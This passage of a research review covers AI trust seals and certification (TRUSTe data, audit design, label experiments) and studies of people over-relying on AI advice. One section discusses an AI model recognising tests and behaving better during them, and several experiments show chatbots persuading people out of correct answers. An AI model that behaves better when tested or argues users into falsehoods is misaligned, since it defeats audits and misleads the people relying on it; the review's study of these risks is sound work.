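| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to fail as sites without it. TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the sites that passed and 0.38% of those that failed. About 19 in 20 of the sites it certified still passed, so the seal was only a mild reason for suspicion.

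TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and it decided that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything. One member, Direct Revenue, made advertising software that reinstalled itself after users removed it. BBBOnLine examined applicants more thoroughly, and its members did better, but the difference could be chance, because about seven of its 287 sites would have failed at the general rate. Its process was also slow, and it had issued only 631 certificates. It later closed the programme to new applicants.

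When an early version of the study appeared, TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, saying that 12% of applicants didn't earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. The findings could still be right, because a certifier can reject 12% of applicants and still certify a worse group than average if bad sites are more likely to apply. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's privacy rules did not restrict. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that users took the seal as a general sign of good practice. The difference between certified and uncertified sites also remained, though smaller, among sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

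TRUSTe's membership seems to have become less trustworthy over time. The share of untrustworthy members, including less popular sites, was zero among the 28 members in January 1998, 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. The early figures are rough because Edelman judged past members by their later behaviour. Edelman suggests that a seal starts with reputable members, and that users are slow to notice when worse ones join and benefit from its reputation. If that's right, the quality of a new AI seal's first few holders is weak evidence about later ones.

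### From the marker to the user's judgement

A seal can separate good systems from bad ones and still fail if users misread it. Liao and Sundar's MATCH model starts from performance, process and purpose, the same qualities as in Lee and See's account. Users find cues to these qualities in the system's output, in information about how it works, and in their interaction with it. A seal may trigger a mental shortcut such as "an authority approved it, so it must be good".

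Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if the company uses it truthfully, it reflects one of these real qualities, and it leads the intended users to judge that quality fairly accurately. The same cue can therefore be warranted for one person and not another. In their hypothetical example, an app called HealthChecker suggests diagnoses and explains which symptoms led to them. A doctor can check whether the reasoning makes sense, whereas a patient may just be impressed that there is an explanation. Doctors' ratings of the app's diagnoses would be a better cue for the patient. The app's sleek design also raises patients' trust, but it reflects none of the relevant qualities.

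To discourage false cues, Liao and Sundar recommend "expensive" ones, which take a company substantial time, money or infrastructure to produce. Examples are thorough documentation, favourable audits and certification by established boards. They accept that this could squeeze out small companies. But Spence's condition requires a cue to be more expensive to produce for a bad system than for a good one. A polished display of explanations, which they consider more expensive than a simple accuracy figure, probably costs about as much to build for a bad model as for a good one. They also treat a certificate from HealthChecker's internal review board as a sound cue for patients, though a careless company could set up a lenient board fairly cheaply.

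The Trustworthiness Assessment Model of Schlicker and colleagues helps to find where the path from cue to judgement breaks. Imagine a certified app that checks photographs of moles for skin cancer, and is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark skin. A patient with dark skin could misjudge it for any of these reasons:

- **Relevance:** the certifier measured only overall accuracy, which is a poor guide for this patient.
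- **Availability:** the certifier measured both figures but published only a logo.
- **Detection:** both figures are on the certifier's website, behind a link that the patient never opens.
- **Utilisation:** the patient reads the figures but gives more weight to two occasions when the app was right.

Each break needs a different repair. Publishing more data would fix the second, for instance, but do nothing for the fourth.

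Most people also rely on judgements others have already made. Schlicker and colleagues call the results, such as certificates and coworkers' recommendations, secondary cues. These cues save effort but omit information. For example, a developer might tell a certifier how accurate the app is but not how many of its alarms are false, and the certifier's logo then conveys even less.

People along this chain may also have different standards. A novice might reasonably trust a diagnostic system that is right 85% of the time, while an expert who does better than that alone might want 95%. A certificate based on the novice's standard would mislead the expert even if everyone involved was honest and careful.

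### Certificates that go out of date

An AI system may change within a month, whereas a fridge stays much the same for years after it gets an energy label. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose independent audits of the companies that build the most capable AI. They warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

The loss of information can be large. The best seal in the earlier table is held by 270 trustworthy systems and 70 others. If updates make a fifth of the 270 untrustworthy and improve none of the other 70, the chance that a certified system is trustworthy falls from 79% to 64%, even though every certificate was correct when it was issued.

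Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, at intervals. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and software would monitor fast-changing parts continuously. This approach suits AI better than a fixed term of two or three years, but a developer that updates its model every few weeks would need quick, cheap retesting to stay certified.

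In *AI Certification*, a summary of research on certification schemes, Schuett (2021) suggests building in ways to update the criteria and emphasising human and institutional factors, which change less as technology advances. Such certificates would last longer, but they are less informative about the answers a user gets.

### Tests that miss real use

A model might do well in a test with clearly written medical questions and badly at a clinic whose patients describe their symptoms vaguely.

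Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at a company's governance, computing hardware and internal use of AI as well as its models. That would reveal risks that a model test misses, but an auditor at the developer's office still wouldn't see how a clinic uses the system. Papakonstantinou and colleagues would have assessors examine the deployed system itself, including how the deployer has configured it, logs its use and handles complaints. They also point to aviation and medicine, where reports of accidents and side effects continue to come in after approval. Assessing deployed systems could be expensive, because many deployments of the same model would each need a separate assessment.

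Testing in the right setting still isn't enough if a model can recognise a test and behave better during it. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. If this kind of behaviour raises the pass rate for bad systems in the earlier table from 10% to 60%, the chance that a system with the seal is trustworthy falls from 79% to 39%.

Monitoring a model in ordinary use can help, since the model then has less reason to treat the situation as a test. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and to have access to the model's internal workings and training process. They define four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, though an honest company could still have been misled by its model's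 behaviour in tests. The top two levels aren't yet feasible.

### Assessors paid by the companies they assess

Edelman notes that TRUSTe earned a fee only when it certified a site. Strict certifiers also risk losing customers to lenient ones, and an applicant rejected by one certifier can try another. Suppose a bad system has a 10% chance of passing any one assessment, and its maker applies to five certifiers whose mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one approves it is 41%. If every maker applied to five certifiers, and good systems had a 90% chance of passing each assessment, the chance that a system with a seal was trustworthy would drop from 79% to 51%, without any certifier lowering its standards.

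Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A certification scheme could easily adopt some of these rules now, but changing who pays requires another funder, such as a government, an insurer or buyers as a group.

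Others propose ways to discourage lax certification. Edelman suggests holding certifiers liable when they carelessly approve an untrustworthy applicant, and publishing consumers' complaints about certified companies. Papakonstantinou and colleagues recommend regular checks on whether different certifiers reach consistent decisions. Brundage and colleagues want a body that oversees auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, as well as independent studies of audit quality with public results. If those studies retested a random sample of certified systems, buyers could estimate how many systems with a given seal are bad.

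## Do labels make people trust the right systems?

A seal that separates good AI systems from bad ones is useful only if people notice it and rely more on the systems that carry it. Researchers have run several experiments on this since 2023, and in most of them a label raised people's trust. But the products were usually imaginary, so the researchers could not check whether the trust ratings were warranted.

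### How much trust a label adds

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, ran the first study of how ordinary users react to such labels. They interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 Swiss residents, matched to the census by age and gender. The study used the Digital Trust Label, the Swiss consumer label that Papakonstantinou and colleagues rated highly as a market signal. Each respondent picked one high-stakes use of AI (diagnosing illness, screening job applicants or approving loans) and one low-stakes use (suggesting music, planning routes or comparing prices). Respondents rated both systems, read about the label, and then rated the systems again, assuming both had earned it.

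| Average rating, 0 to 100 | Without the label | With the label | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | 4.6 |

These increases are modest. People still trusted a certified high-stakes system less than an uncertified low-stakes one. Some of the increase may also come from the method, because there was no control group and people who had just read about a label could guess what the researchers were looking for when they got the same question again.

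The interviews suggest that people got more reassurance from the label than its contents justified. The label has 35 criteria, covering security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. Eleven of the 12 interviewees understood "security" roughly as the label defines it, but only two understood "fair user interaction" that way. "Reliability" covers matters such as keeping the service running, which is different from getting diagnoses right. One interviewee wanted a criterion for how often the AI is correct, and some warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, 81% preferred an AI system with the label, but only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns.

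de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the problem of asking people twice by assigning them at random to see a label or not. Participants imagined applying to a company that uses an AI system called MyJob to decide who gets an interview. They then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some statements measured cognitive trust, a belief that the system is competent. Others, such as "MyJob cares about my well-being", measured affective trust, which is closer to a feeling that the system is on the user's side. A third group of statements measured whether people intended to use systems like MyJob.

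The researchers recruited 128 participants for the first study through social media and direct messages. The second study had 232 participants and added a fuller label, which listed seven principles of trustworthy AI from an expert group that advised the European Commission. The third used the fuller label with 846 people, nearly all living in the UK and chosen to resemble its population in age, gender and ethnicity.

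| Increase on the 7-point scale | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, simple label | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| Study 2, simple label | 2.06 | 1.53 | 2.21 |
| Study 2, label listing principles | 2.63 | 1.97 | 2.46 |
| Study 3, label listing principles | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The label raised all three ratings every time, so the direction of the effect looks solid, but its size looks less certain. The simple label had about twice as much effect in the second study as in the first, although the imaginary system, the label and the way of finding participants were the same. The difference is too large to put down to chance. The third study is probably the best guide to the general public, because its sample was much larger and less dominated by young, educated people. In that study, the label raised cognitive trust by about 13% of the scale's range,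 not far from the 7 to 9% that Scharowski and colleagues found for trust.

Listing the principles raised cognitive trust by a further 0.55 points and affective trust by 0.41, though this comparison comes only from the second study, which had unusually large effects. The result is slightly worrying because people learned from the list what the certifier cared about, but not how well MyJob had done on any of it. A certifier could therefore gain trust by adding a list of principles to its label without doing more testing.

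In the first and third studies, the label raised affective trust about as much as cognitive trust. This is also odd, because an assessor could check whether a hiring program treats similar applicants alike, but hardly whether it cares about their well-being. People seem to have taken the label as general approval of the system.

The intention ratings also deserve some caution. Applicants seldom decide whether an employer uses AI to screen applications, so agreeing to "use" MyJob commits them to little. Even with a music app, people may say they would use it and then not do so. De Almeida and colleagues found that the rise in trust could statistically account for the rise in intention, but they measured both in the same questionnaire, and someone in a favourable mood would probably rate both highly.

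### Do the stakes matter?

Scharowski and colleagues found larger increases for high-stakes systems. 63% of their respondents said they would prefer a label on these systems, compared with 22% for low-stakes ones. That would suit regulators, who mostly want certificates for medicine, hiring and credit.

The third study by de Almeida and colleagues tested this more directly. They randomly assigned people to systems that either judge job and university applications or recommend songs and television series. Participants agreed that the applications mattered more to them, but the label had about the same effect in both groups.

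The Swiss result may partly reflect participants' initial trust, which averaged 67 for the low-stakes systems and 49 for the high-stakes ones. The low-stakes ratings therefore had less room to rise. Participants had also chosen their own scenarios. The British result seems more reliable, though that study could have missed a small difference.

If the effect really is similar, a label could do more harm where mistakes are more serious. An undeserved increase in trust could delay treatment if the system diagnoses illness, but would waste only a few minutes if it recommends songs.

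### What happens to systems without a label

A label can also change how people see competing products. In the third study by de Almeida and colleagues, every participant rated two systems. Half saw a label on one of the systems, and the other half saw no label on either.

| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Group that saw a label | Group that saw none |
|---|---|---|
| System labelled for one group: cognitive trust | 5.06 | 4.27 |
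| System labelled for one group: intention to use | 4.04 | 3.40 |
| System unlabelled for both: cognitive trust | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| System unlabelled for both: intention to use | 3.03 | 3.32 |

The lower half of the table shows that labelling one system also reduced trust in the unlabelled one. Both groups read the same description of the unlabelled system, but people who could compare it with a certified system thought it less competent and were less keen to use it. Their affective trust was also lower, though that difference could be due to chance. Cognitive trust rose by about 0.8 points for the labelled system and fell by about 0.3 for the unlabelled one, so the fall accounts for roughly a quarter of the gap between them.

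People are right to trust an unlabeled system less if it failed the assessment. But a good system may also have no label, because its maker is a small company that can't afford the fee or is still waiting for an auditor. The spillover lowers trust in these systems too, so a slow certifier would harm the companies in its queue.

The researchers made the missing label hard to overlook by telling participants that some AI systems had received a certificate and that this one "has not received a certification label". Companies wouldn't say this on their websites, so in ordinary life people may not think about the missing label at all.

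Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, studied that more common kind of absence. One hundred people from Germany and Austria looked at 16 imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants from imaginary brands. Some products had no label, and others had a traffic-light label, with green for high trustworthiness, yellow for intermediate and red for low. The colours were random, but participants were told that they reflected the same seven European principles. They were not told what standard a product had to meet for each colour.

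Trust, acceptance and the intention to use a product all rose from red to yellow to green, and people were willing to pay more for better grades. Advertising slogans such as "Listens. Thinks things through." made no difference. People rated products with no label about the same as yellow ones. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) reports the same pattern in an earlier experiment with 102 people, which used grades for privacy and data security. In that experiment, people rated the unlabelled products before they had seen any grades, so they might have chosen the middle of the scale because they had no better basis for a rating. The 2026 experiment mixed the unlabelled products in with red, yellow and green ones, and people still treated them as average.

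Pfeuffer calls this a bias, which seems too strong for the experiment. An unlabelled product there was no worse than any other, so "average" was a sensible guess. That guess becomes a mistake when makers can choose whether to show a label.

Suppose there are 100 AI products, of which 30 are good, 40 middling and 30 poor, and only the good ones earn a voluntary pass-or-fail seal. If people treat every product without a seal as middling, they judge the 40 middling products correctly but trust the 30 poor ones too much. The makers of the poor products have no reason to apply, because they would fail and people already treat their products as middling. Voluntary grades wouldn't solve this, because makers expecting a low grade wouldn't display it, so grades would have to be compulsory to expose the poor products.

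People could in principle reason that a company with a good product would have had it certified. The spillover that de Almeida and colleagues found suggests that people do this a little when told that the certificate is missing. Even then, participants rated the uncertified system 3.92 for cognitive trust, almost exactly the middle of the scale.

Pfeuffer therefore argues for compulsory labels with several levels. The case against pass-or-fail seals is good, but compulsory grades need an agreed way to tell a green product from a yellow one, and Pfeuffer thinks objective criteria for this don't exist yet. A single colour for seven principles could also hide the information a user needs. For example, a voice assistant might be rated yellow because it protects data very well but gets many answers wrong.

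Two further results suggest that people respond to the label itself as much as to what it certifies. In the 2025 experiment, Pfeuffer found that written labels produced more trust than coloured lights, although both conveyed the same grades. In the 2026 experiment, people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly reacted more strongly to the colours, giving green products higher marks and red ones lower. This would be an advantage if the grades were accurate, but they were random, so the people who felt best informed were swayed most by grades that carried no information.

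Labels that mark images as AI-generated carry a similar risk, because users may take them as a judgment on the accompanying claim. Someone might disbelieve an accurate flood warning because a newspaper illustrated it with a generated image. Sandra Höltervennhoff of CISPA, a German research centre for information security, studied how these labels affect the credibility of information. *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026), a press release, describes the work. To judge such labels fairly, researchers have to test true and false claims separately. If a label reduces belief in both by the same amount, readers believe falsehoods less but are no better at telling them from the truth.

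### People also judge the issuer

Not every study has found that seals raise trust. In a preregistered online experiment, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (*In seal we trust*, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to people's trust in AI systems. Trust rose only among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. People who readily trust institutions may also readily trust technology, so a more respected issuer wouldn't necessarily have raised trust among everyone else.

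*Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures* reports a similar result. In this experiment, 180 people considered employers that used either AI or humans for job interviews. They found the employers that used AI less attractive, partly because the procedure seemed less fair. How much a certificate helped depended heavily on whether people found the certificate itself trustworthy.

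This may explain why de Almeida and colleagues found such consistent effects. In their third study, participants who saw the label also read that a specialist foundation had awarded it and that a panel of experts had checked the system, and they had no reason to doubt this. Someone who sees an unfamiliar logo on a website has only the company's word that the system was checked, and may reasonably ignore the logo.

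Real issuers would face more suspicion. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 developers, users and interested laypeople about a label modelled on the EU's energy label, with grades for a model's accuracy, robustness and energy efficiency. Some wanted a central issuer, so that companies couldn't each make up their own label. Others preferred to see the certification method and check it themselves. According to *AI Labels*, a Lamarr Institute article about the study, half of the interviewees doubted that issuers would be objective, and some feared bribery. None of the interviewees could name an obvious authority to issue the label.

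They also misread parts of the label, including the word "robustness" and the overall score. An overall score that combines accuracy with energy use can easily mislead, because a model that uses less energy may score higher than a more accurate one. That ranking might be useful to a company with a large electricity bill, but not to a patient, who would care more about accuracy.

If people trust a label because of its issuer's reputation, the issuer needs to deserve that reputation. A famous issuer can make a seal more persuasive without making it more accurate, as with TRUSTe's web seal.

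### Is the trust in the right place?

The experiments above tested how people react to a label, not whether good systems are more likely to have it. The researchers changed only the label, and trust changed with it. By the standard of Jacovi and colleagues, that trust was not warranted, because the system's quality did not cause it.

It could still be useful in a market with an honest certifier. Of the systems it would lead people to, 79% would be trustworthy with the best of the hypothetical seals described earlier, and 22% with the worst. A questionnaire about an imaginary fridge would give the same results with either seal.

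A better experiment would use a working AI system and vary its accuracy separately from its seal. Participants might identify plant diseases from photographs with help from an assistant that is right 90% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. Half of each group would see a seal. Everyone would answer first, see the assistant's advice, and then decide whether to change their answer.

Suppose that, without a seal, people accept 70% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, and that a seal raises both figures by ten percentage points. Over 100 photographs, the results would be:

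| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate assistant, no seal | 63 | 4 |
| Accurate assistant, seal | 72 | 5 |
| Poor assistant, no seal | 42 | 16 |
| Poor assistant, seal | 48 | 20 |

With the accurate assistant, the seal leads people to accept nine more right answers and one more wrong one. With the poor assistant, it leads them to accept six more right answers and four more wrong ones, which causes net harm if a wrong diagnosis does twice as much harm as a right one does good. A trust questionnaire would show a similar increase in trust for both assistants.

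A seal for a whole system can at most help people choose a better system or rely less on a worse one, because it doesn't show which of the system's answers are wrong. The experiment therefore needs a second part, in which people choose among several assistants. The seals would go mostly to accurate assistants in one group, to assistants picked at random in a second, and mostly to poor assistants in a third. If the first group did much better than it would have without seals, that would show the good an honest certifier can do. The third group's losses would show how much harm a bad certifier can cause.

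It would also help to give some participants the accuracy figure, because comparing it with a seal would show how much useful information the seal leaves out. The market experiment by Erlei and colleagues gave people such figures for systems that actually differed in quality, but it tested scores rather than seals. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on detecting lies, also told some participants how accurate the AI was before they made their final guess. In one version, they learned that it had been right in only one set out of five.

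At least one team has run something close to the first part. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI of a research paper with the same name, describes an online experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The experiment compared certified with uncertified systems, and reliable with unreliable ones. This account is second-hand, so its details are less certain than those of the studies above.

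Before using the system, people trusted certified versions more (3.53 against 3.19 on the study's scale) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). Once they had used it, reliability mattered most and the certificate no longer had a direct effect on trust. A certified system that performed badly also disappointed people more than an uncertified one, and the disappointment lowered their trust. These results are encouraging because they suggest that people can correct a misleading first impression. They also give makers of poor systems some reason to avoid a certificate they don't deserve.

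The results for reliance are harder to interpret. When the system was unreliable, people with a certified version were more likely to follow its correct advice. OwnYourAI presents this as more appropriate reliance, but the poor assistant in the table above would produce the same result, since its seal leads people to accept more advice, both correct and wrong. The summary gives no figure for how often people with a certified system also followed its wrong advice, which is needed to tell whether their reliance was more appropriate.

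The recovery in trust also depended on people being able to tell fairly soon that the system was unreliable. Chatbot users often can't, so the extra trust and lower vigilance that come with a certificate could last as long as they use the product.

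## How much do people over-rely on AI, and why?

People followed faulty machines long before chatbots existed. Aviation researchers called this automation bias, a tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations and disregard evidence against them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports that researchers later found the same bias among doctors who used computerised decision aids. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that the bias can lead people to act wrongly or fail to act. A pilot might shut down a healthy engine because a display reports a fire, or overlook a fuel leak because no alarm sounded.

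*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review of aviation, medicine and the military in which Parasuraman and Manzey explained automation bias by how people divide their attention. Someone monitoring several things will pay the least attention to the one that seems to work without supervision.

Unlike a cockpit alarm, a chatbot can respond to its user's objections. This could help people find its mistakes, since questioning may expose weak arguments, or it could help the chatbot persuade them to accept a wrong answer.

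### Five conversations with an adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people notice that an AI adviser keeps misleading them. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard, and participants in the first experiment got 49% right.

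They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that the researchers had told to argue as persuasively as possible for a particular answer. Over the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or never right, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

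The table shows how many people the adviser won over in the fifth conversation.

| | Always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Experiment 4, AI adviser, feedback | 90% | 55% | not tested |
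| Experiment 4, human adviser, feedback | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The percentages are higher in the first two experiments because participants were close to guessing on the last question. In the third, the last question was the one each participant was most confident they had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, so the adviser's last piece of advice was wrong for everyone.

When people got feedback, they learned to doubt an adviser that was never right, and only 21% gave up their correct answer. But when an adviser made its first mistake after being right four times in a row, 67% of people gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of. Their trust was reasonable given what they had seen, but it made the mistake much more harmful.

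Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. A consistently wrong adviser persuaded 48% of people and a consistently right one 38%, a gap that could be due to chance. But people did resist bad arguments to some extent. In the earlier conversations of the third experiment, an adviser arguing for the truth prevailed 81% of the time without feedback, compared with 48% for one arguing for a falsehood. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

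People who had concluded that an adviser was unreliable still sometimes followed its advice. In the first experiment, participants rated the adviser that was never right at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% had just followed its last piece of advice.

The fourth experiment compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers. Across all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. This gap doesn't show that people prefer advice because it comes from a machine. Nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had, although 94% of those with the AI guessed correctly. The human advisers were other participants, who often knew little about the question and wrote messages about a quarter as long as the AI's. In an earlier experiment described in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*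 (2026), inaccurate advice made people less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human.

These experiments probably overstate how easily a chatbot misleads people in ordinary life. Participants earned nothing for being right and were not allowed to look anything up, which is how a careful user would normally get feedback. The chatbot was also instructed to defend false answers, whereas real assistants make scattered mistakes. The finding about missing feedback comes only from the first three experiments, which used students at one American university. Five short conversations in one sitting also can't show what people learn about an assistant over a year.

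In three experiments reported in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), 1,372 people worked on reasoning problems and could choose whether to consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set it to give right answers to some problems and wrong answers to others. Participants consulted it on more than half of the problems. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, people working alone got about 46% right. Accuracy rose to 71% when the chatbot was right and fell to about 31% when it was wrong. People accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking* in Ars Technica.

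In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people earned money for correct answers and got feedback on each problem, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. This seems to conflict with the strong effect of feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. The likely explanation is that people can easily learn from feedback to ignore an adviser that is always wrong, but when a chatbot is mostly useful, as most real assistants are, learning that it got the last problem wrong doesn't help them much in judging its next answer.

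### What heavy reliance looks like

These experiments recorded people's answers but not how they reached them. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) logged the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a chatbot whose answers deliberately included plausible falsehoods. Participants ranked survival equipment for the moon or a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's travel advice, for example, included wrong admission prices and attractions that were not in the city. The researchers measured how much of the false information ended up in people's finished work and looked for habits associated with higher or lower amounts.

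People who over-relied heavily on the chatbot copied and pasted five or six times a minute while planning the trip, usually whole paragraphs, and edited little. Others pasted one to three times and often revised the text afterwards. When ranking equipment, heavy over-reliers went back to the chatbot for each item, while others read its answer once and ranked the items themselves. People who over-relied less tended to read the task carefully before asking for anything.

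Nine participants who over-relied heavily on the chatbot paused for a long time during the ranking task, then typed and reworked a question to it. Some had noticed a possible mistake, but they raised their doubts with the chatbot that had made it. One participant wrote, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me." Biswas and Lin also found users questioning the chatbot about its own claims in real conversations.

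Some of these habits appeared in very few people, and the study can't show that they cause over-reliance. Someone short of time, or not very interested in Copenhagen, might paste more and check less. Participants had 15 minutes per task, and the researchers told them to use the chatbot.

In daily life, people often get AI advice from a company or public body they already deal with. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed the research on this and found few direct studies. They distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. A guest who asks a hotel's chatbot about cancellation fees might doubt the answer but not look it up, or look it up and misread the policy. All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined scepticism. So it isn't yet clear whether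 a hotel's name makes guests less suspicious, or whether suspicious guests don't check.

### Doctors and lawyers

Expertise offers some protection against over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The product was imaginary and its suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, so these figures don't show how often radiologists make mistakes with a real tool.

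In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. One group could consult error-free ChatGPT recommendations, and the other could consult ones with deliberate errors in three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult them, according to NEJM Clinician. The average diagnostic score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice.

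If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 23 percentage points. But the comparison group had good advice rather than no advice, so some of the gap comes from the other doctors missing that help. The trial therefore can't show how much harm the errors did.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions before and after seeing the AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. But in the 48 cases where the doctor was initially right and the AI was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer 17 times (35%).

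Those 17 cases were also 2.3% of the 736 decisions in the study. Over-reliance can look alarming or reassuring depending on which of these two percentages a report gives. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts dropped a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the equivalent figure was 0.2%. Both are shares of all assessments, so a low figure may mean that people resisted bad advice or that the AI seldom gave any.

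Evidence from ordinary practice is more limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics. The researchers checked whether doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments by comparing the notes of doctors whose patients had used it with the notes of those whose patients hadn't. They could barely tell the two sets apart. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what doctors did when an assessment was wrong.

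Some lawyers have clearly relied too much on AI. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have punished lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI system had invented. These lawyers could have caught the errors, since anyone with a legal database can check whether a case exists. But we can't use the sanctions to estimate how common over-reliance is, because nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and checked its citations, or how many invented citations went unnoticed.

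### Why people miss the errors

A well-argued answer is more persuasive than a bare one, whether or not it is right. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues gave some participants a one-line hint, such as "The correct answer is A", instead of a conversation. On the last question, 17% of people changed their minds after the hint and 42% after the conversation, although both supported the same wrong answer. Pooling all four experiments, they estimated that when people were only 50% confident in their own answer, and so most needed advice, the AI was about equally persuasive arguing for truth and for falsehood. When people were 90% confident, the AI was about 17 percentage points more persuasive arguing for the truth.

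This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a confident tone, because the conversations also contained reasons and replies to objections. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

Apparent evidence can have the same effect as a good argument. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors who thought that a cited source supported the AI's wrong answer gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Those who saw no supporting source did so in 2 of 25. The numbers are small, and doctors already inclined to accept an answer may have judged its sources more favorably. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) controlled the evidence more tightly. Its 240 participants judged used-car prices with an AI system that assessed both photographs and technical specifications.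 Showing people that the two assessments agreed made them follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. Agreement usually makes an answer more likely to be right, but the researchers had arranged for this system to be right 75% of the time whether or not its assessments agreed.

Feedback is often missing because people tend to ask about things they don't know. It may also come too late, or people may be unable to interpret it. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on a job application and gets no interview can't tell whether the advice was bad or another candidate was better.

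Checking also takes time. If an assistant is wrong once in five answers and checking each answer takes five minutes, a user spends about 25 minutes for each error found. That is worthwhile for a drug dose but probably not for a trivia question. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. Blanchard and colleagues think this explains why links to sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone can increase it. A link makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete. But links help only if users read the source properly, as the case of the doctors misled by citations shows.

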